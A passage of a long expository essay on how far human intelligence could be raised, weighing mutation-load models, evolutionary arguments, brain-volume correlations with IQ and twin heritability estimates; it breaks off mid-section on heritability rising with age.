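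A distance in SD depends on the scale used. The mutation-free type in this example is 18 SD above average if we count mutations, but 44 SD if we measure fitness directly. In Galeota-Sprung and colleagues' model, each mutation removed raises fitness by a percentage, so the absolute gains grow as more are removed. They calculate that someone with no harmful mutations would have about five times the average fitness, while the fittest of a billion people would have only about 1.6 times.

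The assumption that harmful mutations act independently also has a problem. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* (Bergen, 2015) cites an estimate of 2.2 new harmful mutations per person per generation. If each mutation lowered a child's chance of survival by a fixed percentage, only 11 per cent of children would survive, and women would need about 18 children each to keep the population steady, far more than they have.

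Perhaps people mostly compete with each other, so they need only have fewer harmful mutations than other people. Another possibility is that mutations do proportionally more damage to people who already have many. In Bergen's model, each mutation subtracts a fixed amount from fitness, which is a larger share of what remains when fitness is already low. Selection then removes mutations faster. With s at 0.01, the average number of mutations falls from 220 to about 69, and the distance to the mutation-free type falls from about 15 SD to roughly 8.

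### From fitness to ability

These models all describe fitness, and only some harmful mutations will affect how well a person thinks. If one new harmful mutation in ten does, then U for those mutations is 0.1 in the earlier example, where total U was 1. At s = 0.01, people would carry about 10 of them, and someone with none would be about 3 SD above average. At s = 0.001, people would carry about 100, and someone with none would be about 10 SD above average. Weaker selection leaves more room for improvement because it lets more of these mutations build up.

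This calculation doesn't depend on why a mutation lowers fitness. A mutation might slightly impair thinking and also weaken the heart, and selection might remove it only because of the heart. Maxwell points out that we know little about how fitness relates to mental ability. He is replying to the geneticist Michael Lynch, who claimed in 2016 that relaxed natural selection is lowering human physical and mental performance by 1 per cent per generation. Maxwell argues that Lynch's figure is about fitness in our ancestors' environment, and asks what fall in IQ would correspond to a 1 per cent fall in that fitness.

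Also, the SDs in the table equal ordinary IQ SDs only if harmful mutations cause all the differences in IQ. Researchers disagree about how much of the variance these mutations cause. If they caused a quarter of it, they alone would give IQ an SD of 7.5 points. At L = 100, removing all of them from an otherwise average person would then add 75 points, or 5 ordinary SDs. This is less than Hsu's guess of +6 SD for von Neumann, but a person who was also lucky in other ways could score well above that.

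### How hard the design is to improve

Someone could remove harmful mutations without understanding how brains work. The undamaged version at each site is usually the one that nearly everybody else has, so in principle copying it would be enough. Once all the harmful mutations were gone, any further gain would need a different design, or at least different variants. The number of faults in the present design doesn't show how hard those would be to find.

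Grace argues only that we can't use the range of human ability to judge how hard it is to improve intelligence by design. Like AI Impacts, she sets no upper limit on what a better design could do.

AI Impacts describes some evidence that would be more informative. If human intelligence were rising quickly because of new features in the brain's architecture, that would suggest that improvements to the design are not very hard to find. If people became much smarter when their brains used more energy for thinking, that would suggest large gains from scaling a brain up.

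## Third view: the ablest people are near the limit

On the ceiling view, von Neumann and a few others were already close to the best that a human brain can do. People who hold this view point out that nobody seems to have been far ahead of von Neumann or Einstein. They also argue that natural selection would already have spread any easy way of making brains better. On the fixed-design view, by contrast, even von Neumann could have carried hundreds of harmful mutations, which would put him well below the limit.

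### Nobody ten times better than von Neumann

Jacob Cannell (2023), an engineer who works on AI, defended a version of the ceiling view in the discussion of his post *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. The post disputes the idea that an AI system could go from human level to vastly beyond it within days or hours. A commenter, Vivek, objected that Einstein was far more productive than an average person although his brain did no more computation, and asked why software couldn't keep improving in the same direction.

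Cannell answered that the most intelligent people show the brain's upper potential, where ability levels off. He doubted that von Neumann was ten times better than Einstein, the mathematician Terence Tao or the chess champion Garry Kasparov. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so he thought at least a few should have been 10 or 100 times better than von Neumann if the human brain allowed it, but he saw no evidence of any.

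Cannell also thought that reputations exaggerate how far ahead the best people are. One person often gets most of the credit for a scientific advance, so Einstein is far more famous than Lorentz and Minkowski, who did closely related work. In his view, von Neumann was an ordinary genius who could also calculate extremely fast. That speed was very useful before computers and led people to overestimate his other abilities.

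Cannell and Vivek mostly agreed about the range below the top. Vivek was 90 per cent confident that 1,000 Einsteins would contribute more than 10,000 average scientists in theoretical physics, but only 60 per cent confident in chemistry. Cannell roughly agreed, though both men were guessing.

The argument from 100 billion people is weaker than it sounds, because extreme scores are very rare on a normal curve. Suppose von Neumann was at +6 SD, as Hsu guesses, and each further SD doubles what a person can achieve. Someone who could achieve ten times as much as von Neumann would be at about +9.3 SD, a level that only one person in 10²⁰ would reach. We wouldn't expect to find anyone at that level among 100 billion people, even if the best possible human were at +30 SD. If each SD multiplied achievement by ten instead, that person would only need to be at +7 SD, but the chance that anyone had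 reached that level would still be only about one in eight.

Most of those 100 billion people also lived before there was much science to contribute to. Someone with a better brain than von Neumann's could have spent their life farming, and we would never have heard of them.

To show that the ablest people are near a limit, Cannell would need some other reason to think they have little left to gain. He initially mentioned harmful mutations, which hold most people back. If the ablest people had hardly any, they would be near the limit. But in the same discussion he recalled that genetic studies had ruled out harmful mutations as the main cause of differences in IQ, although they still have a sizeable effect. He thought IQ was more like height, with many common variants adding up. That is close to Hsu's position, and on Hsu's assumptions even the luckiest person so far lacks hundreds of favourable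 variants.

Cannell also argues that evolution has explored possible brain designs very widely over hundreds of millions of years, and has arrived at similar solutions in distantly related animals. He concludes that brains are reasonably close to Pareto-efficient, meaning that you can't improve one feature much without making another worse. Heavier cars, for example, are safer but use more fuel.

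A Pareto-efficient brain could still become more intelligent if it used more energy or space. Cannell says he isn't claiming that the human brain is perfectly optimised for intelligence. He describes it as a standard primate brain that is larger and learns for longer, and he credits language with much of what humans have achieved. A chimpanzee's brain may be just as efficient as ours, but a more intelligent primate still evolved.

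### Algernon's law

Yudkowsky (1996) gave an early version of the argument from evolution as a teenager, proposing in *Algernon's Law* that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He named the law after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes the mouse and then a man much more intelligent, but only temporarily.

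If a single mutation could make people far more intelligent without doing harm, it should already have spread to everyone. We don't see anything like this, so either no single mutation has such a large effect, or any that does also causes harm that outweighs the benefit.

A helpful mutation spreads faster the more it raises fitness. According to Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), a mutation that raises fitness by 10 per cent takes 92 generations, or about 2,300 years, to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to 50 per cent. With a 0.1 per cent benefit, the same spread takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years.

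Suppose that an extra 15 IQ points gave our ancestors 5 per cent more surviving children. A variant that added 0.3 points would then raise fitness by 0.1 per cent and take 230,000 years to become common, which is not much less than the age of our species. Such a variant could easily be rare today even if it had no hidden drawback. A variant that added 15 points would have spread in less than 5,000 years.

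So Algernon's law is a good reason to doubt that a single mutation with no drawbacks could make an average person as intelligent as von Neumann. It has much less force against Hsu's proposal to combine thousands of variants with tiny effects, because that would be a major enhancement but not a simple one.

The law is also an odd reason to think that the ablest people are near a limit. If selection had brought intelligence to the best level for survival and reproduction, most people would be close to that level and von Neumann would be far above it. His abilities show that people can be well above average, and the law only implies that this would have made them less likely to survive and reproduce.

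### What more intelligence might cost

Larger brains need more energy and longer wiring, and signals take longer to cross them. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, doubling the width of a nerve fibre doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40 per cent faster. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin expects these constraints to cause diminishing returns rather than a hard limit.

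Having more of a mental ability, such as concentration, can also make a person worse at some tasks. If you are picking berries from bushes five minutes' walk apart, you might pick about 45 per cent of the berries left on a bush in each minute you spend there. If you leave every bush after one minute, you pick about 4.5 bushes' worth of berries an hour. If you stay for three minutes, you pick 6.3, but if you stay for ten, you pick only 4.0 because you spend most of your time looking for the last few berries. Someone who never lost concentration would therefore pick fewer berries than someone who got bored after three minutes.

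Drugs that improve attention sometimes have this sort of effect. In 2005 Randall, Shneerson and File found that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In 2009 Farah and colleagues gave people amphetamines and tested them on a puzzle in which they had to find a word that links several others. The drugs helped people who were bad at the puzzle but worsened the performance of people who were good at it.

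An extreme memory can cause problems too. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory had no limit that Luria could find. Shereshevskii was bad at remembering faces because he noticed every change of expression and found it hard to pick out what stayed the same.

These cases show that increasing one ability in an existing brain can do harm, but not that abilities generally come at each other's expense. If abilities did, people who did well on one cognitive test would tend to do badly on others, but scores on all the tests correlate positively. A drug that makes someone concentrate for longer is also very different from a brain that is better at working out when to stop.

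### Improvements that selection could have missed

Bostrom and Sandberg suggest testing any proposed improvement to human beings by asking why we haven't already evolved it. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. If nobody can answer it, the improvement may well have a hidden drawback. But there are some good answers, and several apply to intelligence.

The environment has changed in ways that make a larger brain less of a disadvantage. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborn babies the share is around 60 per cent. Meeting that need was hard when food was often scarce, but it is easy for people who have plenty to eat. Larger heads also made childbirth more dangerous, but doctors can now perform caesarean sections. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore think that slightly more brain growth before birth, or slightly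 longer growth in infancy, could be good for people today even though it would have been harmful in the past.

Our ancestors may already have overcome one limit on brain size, the food supply. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks that they could not have fed much larger brains until they learned to cook, about 1.5 million years ago. In her account, cooking let them get more calories from the same food, and their brains grew from perhaps 40 billion neurons to 86 billion.

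The demands on people have changed as well. Bostrom and Sandberg say that hunter-gatherers seem to have had little need to count beyond five or ten, so selection would not have favoured a talent for calculus. They give this as a reason to think some abilities could improve if others that we now need less, such as noticing predators in our peripheral vision, got worse.

This answer is most convincing for larger brains, because we know roughly what the disadvantages were and why they are smaller now. For most of the variants in Hsu's calculation, nobody knows whether there was a disadvantage, let alone whether it has gone away.

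Another answer is that selection doesn't always favour what people want. A variant spreads if the people who carry it leave more descendants, whether or not it makes their lives better. Bostrom and Sandberg note that in many modern societies people with higher IQs have fewer children. Someone might reasonably want to be better at mathematics even if it meant having a smaller family. Yudkowsky went further and proposed creating specialists, with more neurons devoted to one ability and fewer to others. In our ancestors' environment, excelling at one thing would not have made up for a fatal weakness at another, but today a specialist could solve problems that nobody else can.

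Bostrom and Sandberg say that, besides pointing out that our goals differ from what selection favors, we should be able to explain how the change would reduce fitness, and then decide whether we mind. Having fewer children by choice might be acceptable. If we can't find an explanation, the change could cause a serious illness that we haven't thought of.

Evolution also could not have produced some improvements, such as silicon chips in our heads. It can also miss a large change that would help when a small change in the same direction does harm. Bostrom and Sandberg give the appendix as an example. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection can't remove it by shrinking it gradually.

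The same could be true of the brain. Suppose two mutations each do harm alone but raise intelligence together. If one person in a thousand has the first and one in a thousand has the second, only one in a million has both, and about three-quarters of that person's children will inherit just one or neither. Selection would probably remove both mutations before many people had the pair. Someone who edited DNA could add the two together, and Yudkowsky suggested designing packages of such changes.

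This answer doesn't help Hsu much, because his calculation assumes additive effects. It is more useful to people who expect gains from a changed brain design. Hsu's best answer is that variants with very small benefits spread so slowly that they haven't had time to become common.

A variant may also help people who have one copy but harm those who have two. The classic case is the sickle-cell variant, which protects people with one copy from malaria but causes severe anaemia in people with two. Selection can't give everyone one copy, because when both parents have one copy, each child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting two. Bostrom and Sandberg cite indirect evidence that a variant behind Gaucher's disease, a disorder in which fatty substances build up in cells, might help cognition in this way. People with the disease are unusually common in occupations associated with high IQ, though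 this could have other explanations.

### Myers's car and Alexander's reply

Besides ridiculing Hsu's idea, Myers compared it to the approach of a novice designer who wants to build the fastest possible car. The designer goes through the components one at a time and always picks the option that adds the most speed. Nearly every component affects speed a little, including the seats and windows, so the car ends up very fast but uncomfortable, unreliable and dangerous to drive.

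Myers noted that 10,000 genes would be about half of the human genome, and asked whether any of them might also do something else. Hsu's figure counts variable sites in the DNA, and one gene can contain many, so the fraction of genes involved could be smaller. But Myers is surely right that many of the genes have other functions.

Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, found this argument plausible and tried to make it more rigorous. His example was a genetic variant that seems to affect IQ by about 0.3 points. About 20 per cent of both Europeans and Japanese have two copies of the same version. This suggested to him that selection had hardly changed its frequency since the two populations separated, and that the other version must have some advantage of its own. But equally strong selection in both populations would also have kept the frequencies similar, and the variant's effect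 on IQ is small enough that selection may have been very weak.

Alexander then argued that the evidence is against Myers. If intelligence usually came at the expense of other good things, intelligent people should be less healthy than average, but someone with an IQ of 115 is about 20 per cent more likely to live to 76 than someone with an IQ of 100. One study attributed 95 per cent of the link between intelligence and lifespan to genes. People with higher IQs also tend to be taller and fitter and to have less heart disease. Most of the data come from people in the ordinary range, so the pattern may or may not continue among the very ablest.

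The "general fitness factor" in the title of Alexander's post refers to this tendency of good traits to go together. He suggests several possible causes. Harmful mutations might damage the brain and the rest of the body at once. Some gene variants might help people who have one copy and harm people who have two. Other variants might have had drawbacks that matter less now, such as a greater need for calories or weaker resistance to infection. He expects some trade-offs of the kind Myers describes also exist, but thinks these other causes are strong enough to hide them.

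Alexander concludes that a person edited to have an IQ of 150 should have about the same number of trade-offs as someone born with an IQ of 150. Most parents would be happy to have a child born with that IQ, so he thinks that on health grounds they should be happy with an edited child too. He asks his readers whether he is missing something.

He may be, because editing could rely on different variants from the ones that make people naturally intelligent. Suppose there are 100 sites where 10 per cent of people have a fault, and each fault lowers both intelligence and health by one unit. At 50 other sites, 10 per cent of people have a version that raises intelligence by one unit but lowers health by one unit. Intelligence and health would then correlate at about 0.33, so intelligent people would usually be healthier than average.

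The average person has 10 of the faults and lacks 45 of the 50 versions that raise intelligence but harm health. If someone edited every site for the greatest possible intelligence, removing the faults would add 10 units to both traits. Adding the missing versions would add 45 units of intelligence and take away 45 units of health. The edited person would be about 15 SD above average in intelligence and 9.5 SD below average in health, even though more intelligent people tend to be healthier in the rest of the population.

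Removing only the faults would be much safer and would raise both intelligence and health by about 2.7 SD. The danger comes from rare versions that raise intelligence, but Hsu expects most rare versions to lower it. If he is right, the best type would have the common version at nearly every site, and Myers's car would be a poor comparison.

In this example the harms simply add up, but they could also get worse as they accumulate. Alexander imagines ten genes that protect the heart, each of which could be changed to help intelligence instead. Changing one would still leave nine to protect the heart, but changing all ten would leave none. He knows of no reason to think intelligence works like this, but he thinks the possibility should make us more cautious about an IQ of 300 than about an IQ of 150. Studying existing geniuses might not reveal the problem. If one person in ten had each change,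 only one in ten billion would have all ten, so doctors would probably never have seen such a person.

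## Brain volume and test scores: how strong the link is and how far it reaches

Brain volume is easier to study than harmful mutations or hidden trade-offs, because magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can measure it in living people. On average, people with larger brains score slightly higher on cognitive tests. Carl's argument on Econlib about a brain with ten times as many neurons works only if volume is a cause of ability and the pattern continues in brains much larger than today's human brains.

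### Why the first estimate was so high

Before MRI, researchers had to measure the outside of the head. Francis Galton did this with Cambridge students in the 1880s. Such measurements correlate with intelligence at only about 0.19, partly because they are a poor guide to brain volume.

In the first MRI study, *In Vivo Brain Size and Intelligence* (1991), Willerman, Schultz and colleagues scanned 20 men and 20 women, all psychology students, and found a much stronger link. Brain size correlated with IQ at 0.51 in the men, 0.33 in the women, and 0.51 in the sexes combined after accounting for body size. If that last figure were right, brain size would account for about a quarter of the variation in IQ.

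But the students weren't typical. Willerman and colleagues chose people with IQs above 130 or below 103. Leaving out the middle makes a correlation stronger, just as height and weight would correlate more strongly in a room full of jockeys and basketball players than in an ordinary crowd. There is a standard formula for converting a correlation r in one group into the correlation in another group where IQ is more or less spread out:

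r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here u is the standard deviation (SD) of IQ in the general population divided by the SD among the students in the study. *Brain Size and Intelligence*, a teaching page about the study, lists every student's score, and the SD of those scores is 24 points. The SD in the general population is 15, so u is about 0.62, and the correlation of 0.51 among the students corresponds to about 0.35 in the general population.

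Forty people are also too few for a precise estimate. Even without the selection problem, the true correlation could easily have been anywhere from 0.24 to 0.71. The two smallest brains in the study belonged to women with IQs of 135 and 77.

Many other studies have the opposite problem, called range restriction. If all the volunteers are university students, their IQs probably vary less than the population's, which makes the correlation look too weak. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.30 in the whole population would be only about 0.21 among students whose IQs had an SD of 10. Researchers can correct for this if they know the sample's SD, but many papers don't report it.

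### What happened as the evidence grew

Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, describe the early meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. In 2003 Gignac, Vernon and Wickett found an average correlation of 0.37 between brain volume and test scores across 14 samples. In 2005 McDaniel found 0.29 across 37 samples, or 0.33 after correcting for range restriction where he could. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found 0.24 in a much larger collection.

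Pietschnig's team included many unpublished results, some of which they obtained by contacting the researchers. The average correlation was 0.30 in the published results and 0.17 in the unpublished ones. We would expect a gap like this if researchers mostly report correlations that are statistically significant. In a study of 40 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.31 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.24, most studies of that size will miss the threshold, and every study that reaches it will overestimate the link.

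*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of these reviews, covering 194 samples and 26,764 people. The average correlation in healthy people was 0.24, or 0.29 after correcting for range restriction. Newer studies tended to find weaker correlations than older ones, and some statistical checks suggested that weak results were missing from the collection. Adjusting for these lowered the estimate to 0.20 or 0.21, although other methods gave 0.22 to 0.26.

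Pietschnig and colleagues also counted 30 of their 454 correlations as zero, which pushes the average down. The papers had described these correlations as non-significant without giving a number, and the researchers didn't reply to a request for it.

Choices like this can change the answer a great deal. A well-known paper claimed that hurricanes with female names kill more people, but the effect was statistically significant in only 37 of 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data. Pietschnig and colleagues therefore repeated their own analysis in 432 ways, varying which samples they included and how they combined them. The correlation between brain volume and overall IQ was positive every time, ranging from 0.10 to 0.37, with most estimates in the 0.20s.

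They could also rule out some explanations for the disagreement between reviews. Gignac and Bates had objected that the 2015 average included patients, whose illnesses might have affected their scores. The correlation was slightly weaker in patients, at about 0.21, but leaving them out hardly changed the average. McDaniel had found a stronger link in men than in boys, but the correlation in the larger collection was 0.24 for both adults and children.

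### Better tests, stronger correlations

Luck affects test scores but is unrelated to brain size, so an unreliable test weakens the correlation. Gignac and Bates graded the tests in each study as poor, fair, good or excellent. An excellent measure uses at least nine tests of three or more kinds of ability and takes at least 40 minutes. A single five-minute memory test would be poor.

In healthy adults, after correcting for range restriction, researchers found that brain volume had a correlation of 0.39 with scores on excellent measures of intelligence, 0.32 with scores on good ones and slightly over 0.2 with scores on fair ones. They concluded that the best estimate is about 0.40.

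Pietschnig and colleagues think this estimate is too high. When they made the same choices with their larger collection of studies, they got 0.34. The correlation also rose less consistently with the quality of the measure. Without correction for range restriction, it was 0.31 for excellent measures, 0.19 for good ones and 0.33 for fair ones, although only 563 people had taken the fair ones. After allowing for a study's date and whether its result was published, they found that excellent measures raised the correlation by only about 0.06.

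UK Biobank, the health database that GeneSmith and kman also used, provides better evidence for the importance of the test. In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018) found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and test scores among 13,608 of its volunteers. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so selective reporting is unlikely to explain the result. They also controlled for height, social class and ancestry. Ancestry could make brain size and test scores go together even if size made no difference, for example if people from one part of Europe had slightly larger brains and also went to better schools.

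Their main test was poor by Gignac and Bates's standards. Volunteers had two minutes to answer 13 questions, such as "Bud is to flower as child is to?" Repeat scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. Dividing the 0.19 correlation with brain volume by the square root of a value in that range gives about 0.24, roughly what the correlation would be if the test had no random error.

Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, used four tests from the same database. Besides taking the two-minute test, people completed patterns, matched symbols to digits, and joined numbers and letters in alternating order. The team estimated a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and what the four tests have in common. Their earlier estimate, using only the two-minute test, was 0.177.

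Sources give different sample sizes for this study because many volunteers lacked a scan or some of the tests. Of the 29,004 people with at least one test or brain measurement, 18,426 had a scan and at least one test, and 8,092 had a scan and all four tests. Cox and colleagues used a method that can handle incomplete records, so the figure of 0.276 draws on all 18,426. Pietschnig and colleagues count only the 8,092.

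The correlation between brain volume and scores on the tests researchers usually give is probably 0.24 to 0.28. The correlation with ability itself, if we could measure it perfectly across the whole population, might be slightly above 0.3.

### How much difference volume makes

Brains in Cox and colleagues' sample averaged 1,168 cubic centimetres (cm³), with an SD of 111. The table shows what several of the estimates would imply.

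| Correlation | IQ points for each SD of volume | Variance explained | Average volume of people at +4 SD in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 2.9 | 4% | +0.8 SD |
| 0.24 | 3.6 | 6% | +1.0 SD |
| 0.276 | 4.1 | 8% | +1.1 SD |
| 0.34 | 5.1 | 12% | +1.4 SD |
| 0.51 | 7.7 | 26% | +2.0 SD |

With a correlation of 0.24 to 0.28, a brain one SD larger goes with an IQ about 4 points higher, so brain size is not much use for predicting a person's score. Given two people chosen at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher IQ about 58 per cent of the time. Among people with identical brain volumes, IQs would still have an SD of about 14.5 points, compared with 15 in the whole population.

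Ability predicts brain volume equally poorly. People at +4 SD in ability are extremely rare, but their brains should be only about 10 per cent larger than average, and about one person in six has a brain that large. Even at +6 SD, Hsu's guess for von Neumann, the expected volume is only about 1.5 SD above average, so it would not be surprising for a famous scientist to have a brain of ordinary size.

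Most of the differences in ability must therefore come from something other than volume. Carl's argument was about the number of neurons, and it isn't clear how closely volume follows that number. Some research suggests that the neurons' branches also matter, and that people with sparser, better-organised branches tend to be more intelligent.

Cox and colleagues also tested whether other features of the brain were linked to ability. Every part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, correlated positively with ability, but most of the correlations were around 0.1. The correlation was about 0.25 for the thalamus, which relays signals between other parts of the brain, and −0.11 for areas of damage in the white matter, the fibres that connect different regions. Even in people over 63, five measures of the size and condition of the whole brain together explained only 13.6 per cent of the differences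 in ability.

The white matter result fits the fixed-design view in a limited way, because people with more damage score lower. But the damage builds up mainly with age, so it does little to explain why healthy 20-year-olds score differently.

### Whether larger brains cause higher scores

Brain volume and ability could be correlated even if extra volume did not improve ability. A childhood illness or a harmful mutation might stunt the brain's growth and separately impair thinking. The link is about as strong in children as in adults, which is evidence against the idea that it arises only because larger brains have more tissue to spare as people age.

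Comparing siblings rules out many other explanations for the link between brain volume and test scores, because siblings have the same ancestry and usually grow up with the same family income and similar food and schools. If larger brains improve scores, the sibling with the larger brain should tend to score higher.

Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues (2000), in *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, compared 36 pairs of sisters and found no tendency for the sister with the larger brain to score higher. But a correlation from 36 pairs can easily be wrong by 0.3, so the study could have missed a real link. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, found a correlation of 0.18 within families using scans of about 1,000 people, and almost the same correlation, 0.19, using the head circumferences of about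 2,700 others.

This suggests that family background explains some of the ordinary correlation but probably not most of it. Siblings can still differ in other ways, though. One might have had a serious illness, or inherited a mutation that affects both brain size and how well the brain works.

The genetic link between brain volume and intelligence is also weak. In *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020) searched the DNA of 47,316 people for variants associated with larger brains or heads, then compared the results with those of a study of intelligence in 269,867 people. The genetic correlation, which measures how closely variants' effects on one trait match their effects on another, was 0.24. Most of the genetic differences in intelligence therefore have little to do with brain volume.

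For all 24 of the genetic variants most clearly linked to brain volume, the version that went with a larger brain also went with higher intelligence. For the 243 variants most clearly linked to intelligence, the version that went with higher scores also went with a larger brain only 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. We would expect this pattern if volume were one of many causes of ability. However, the sample for brain volume was much smaller than the one for intelligence, so some of the mismatches among the 243 could be errors.

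**Mendelian randomization** uses genetic variants to estimate how much one trait affects another. Each parent passes on one of their two versions of a stretch of DNA at random, so inheriting a variant that enlarges the brain is a bit like being assigned to the treatment group of an experiment. Suppose one variant makes the brain 0.1 SD larger and raises ability by 0.015 SD. If it raises ability only by making the brain larger, 1 SD of extra volume should raise ability by 0.15 SD. Researchers combine estimates like this from many variants.

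Jansen and colleagues estimated that one SD of extra brain volume raises intelligence by 0.154 SD, or just over two IQ points. They also estimated that one SD of extra intelligence raises brain volume by 0.139 SD.

In a 2023 preprint, *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology*, Korologou-Linden, Schuurmans and colleagues did the same with people aged 8 to 81. They estimated that a one-SD increase in intracranial volume, the space inside the skull, raised ability by 0.22 SD, or about three IQ points. A one-SD increase in ability also appeared to increase intracranial volume by 0.40 SD in childhood. The estimate for early adulthood was 0.18 SD, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

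Being more intelligent seems unlikely to make so much difference to the size of a child's skull. An effect of 0.40 would also be larger than the whole correlation between brain volume and test scores, so something else would have to be lowering the correlation. Many of the variants seem more likely to affect brain growth first, and ability partly as a result. Korologou-Linden and colleagues found some evidence for this. Some of the variants they used to represent ability explained more of the variation in brain size than in ability, and when they removed these, the apparent effect of ability on the brain weakened.

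A similar problem could arise in estimates of how much brain volume affects ability. A genetic variant that changes how cells grow might enlarge the brain and also improve its connections. The estimated effect of volume would then include the effect of the better connections. This is a realistic concern because the 92 genes that Jansen and colleagues linked to both volume and ability are mainly involved in regulating cell growth.

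Still, the sibling comparisons and Mendelian randomization rest on different assumptions but give similar estimates, about 0.15 to 0.22. A larger brain probably makes a person somewhat more able, by perhaps two or three IQ points for each SD of brain volume.

### Doubling the brain

Doubling an average brain would add 1,168 cm³, or about 10.5 SD. If each SD went on adding 4.1 points, as Cox and colleagues' correlation implies, someone with a doubled brain would have an IQ of about 144. Using the estimates from Mendelian randomization instead, it would be between 124 and 135. (The SD of 111 cm³ covers men and women together. Within one sex it is about 91 cm³, which would raise the figure of 144 to about 153.)

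This is a small gain for such a large change. About one person in 600 already has an IQ of 144 or more, and most of them have brains much closer to average size than to double that. Reaching +6 SD this way would take a brain about three times the normal size. If ten times as many neurons took up ten times as much space, Carl's example would have an IQ of about 490, but a score that high has no meaning as a rank.

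Extrapolating linearly from the human data gives only weak support to the idea that a moderately larger brain would surpass the most intelligent person so far. There are also good reasons to doubt that the relationship stays linear.

Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.4 SD on average. At 4.1 points per SD, men should score nearly 6 points higher, but according to Cox and colleagues there is little or no difference in average intelligence. The prediction thus fails for a difference of 1.4 SD, and estimating the effect of doubling brain size means applying it to a difference of 10.5 SD.

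Brain volume does correlate with ability within each sex. Cox and colleagues found correlations of 0.26 in women and 0.21 in men, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some of men's extra volume may reflect their larger bodies. Women's brains may also have other features that make up for their smaller size, in which case extra volume could still help if everything else about the brain stayed the same. Either way, a group's average brain size is not a reliable guide to its average ability.

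Another reason for doubt is that people with megalencephaly, a disorder in which the brain grows abnormally large, often have intellectual disabilities or epilepsy.

Some of the genes that Jansen and colleagues linked to ordinary differences in volume are also involved in disorders of this kind. For example, rare mutations in AKT3 can cause megalencephaly, and rare mutations in PTEN can cause an abnormally large head. A common variant might therefore make the brain slightly larger and do no harm, while a drastic mutation in the same gene makes it much larger and causes a disability. This shows that adding volume isn't enough by itself to make a brain work better. It doesn't prove that a very large brain has to work badly, since the mutations also disrupt how brain cells develop.

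The human data also include no brains close to twice the average size. Cox and colleagues left out people with neurological disorders and any measurement more than 4 SD from the average, so the largest brains in their analysis were at most about 1.4 times the average size. Their results don't show whether the relationship holds for larger brains.

By a rough calculation, a study of 8,000 people could miss a slight curve in the link between brain volume and IQ within the normal range, even if that curve would add or subtract 25 points by the time the brain had doubled in size. The estimate of 144 could then be anything from about 119 to 169, and this range doesn't account for the longer wiring and extra energy that a larger brain would need. Experiments on guppies bred for larger brains test enlargement more directly, though in a very different animal.

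Estimating the effect of smaller increases takes much less guesswork. If von Neumann was at +6 SD in ability and was typical of people at that level, his brain was probably about 1.5 SD larger than average. A few healthy people have brains 4 SD larger than average. Someone with a brain that size and all of von Neumann's other advantages would have about 2.5 SD more volume than he had. At two to four IQ points per SD, that would add about 5 to 10 points.

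That would leave a little room above the best person so far, without requiring a brain larger than people already have. It counts slightly against the ceiling view. But this assumes that extra volume helps an exceptional brain as much as an ordinary one, which may not be true.

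## Heritability of cognitive ability and what it leaves open

Differences in brain volume probably account for less than a tenth of the differences in test scores. Genetic differences account for much more, although researchers disagree about whether the share is closer to a third or two-thirds. Hsu's argument depends on heritability being well above zero, because combining existing variants can't raise ability unless they affect it. But even if we knew heritability exactly, we couldn't use it alone to work out how intelligent a person could be.

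### Twins and adopted children

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins have more similar cognitive test scores than fraternal twins, genes are the most likely reason.

Haworth, Wright and colleagues (2010), in *The heritability of general cognitive ability increases linearly*, combined six studies of about 11,000 pairs of twins from the United States, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands. Among young adults, with an average age of 17, scores correlated at 0.82 in identical twins and 0.48 in fraternal twins. A rough estimate of heritability takes three steps:

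1. Identical twins share all the genetic effects and fraternal twins share half. The difference between the correlations, 0.34, is therefore half the genetic share, and doubling it gives a heritability of 68 per cent.
2. Genes account for 0.68 of the identical twins' correlation of 0.82. The other 0.14 is the shared environment, meaning anything outside the genes that makes children in the same home more alike.
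3. The remaining 0.18 covers everything that makes identical twins differ, including test error.

A more exact method gave 66, 16 and 19 per cent.

The calculation assumes that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins'. If being treated more similarly raised identical twins' correlation by 0.05, the true heritability would be 58 per cent, not 68. Interactions between genes can also inflate the estimate, because only identical twins share every combination. But people tend to choose partners of similar ability, so fraternal twins probably share more than half of the relevant variants, which lowers the estimate.

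Adoption gives researchers another way to separate genes from upbringing. Unrelated children raised in one home share an environment but not genes, so any correlation in their cognitive ability should come from the home. A child adopted at birth shares genes with their biological parents but not a home. Combining adoption, twin and family studies still gives an overall heritability of about 50 per cent.

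### Why heritability rises with age

Haworth and colleagues found that the heritability of cognitive ability rose with age, from 41 per cent at an average age of 9 to 55 per cent at 12 and 66 per cent at 17. The share of the differences due to the home fell from 33 per cent at 9 to 18 per cent at 12, and then hardly changed.

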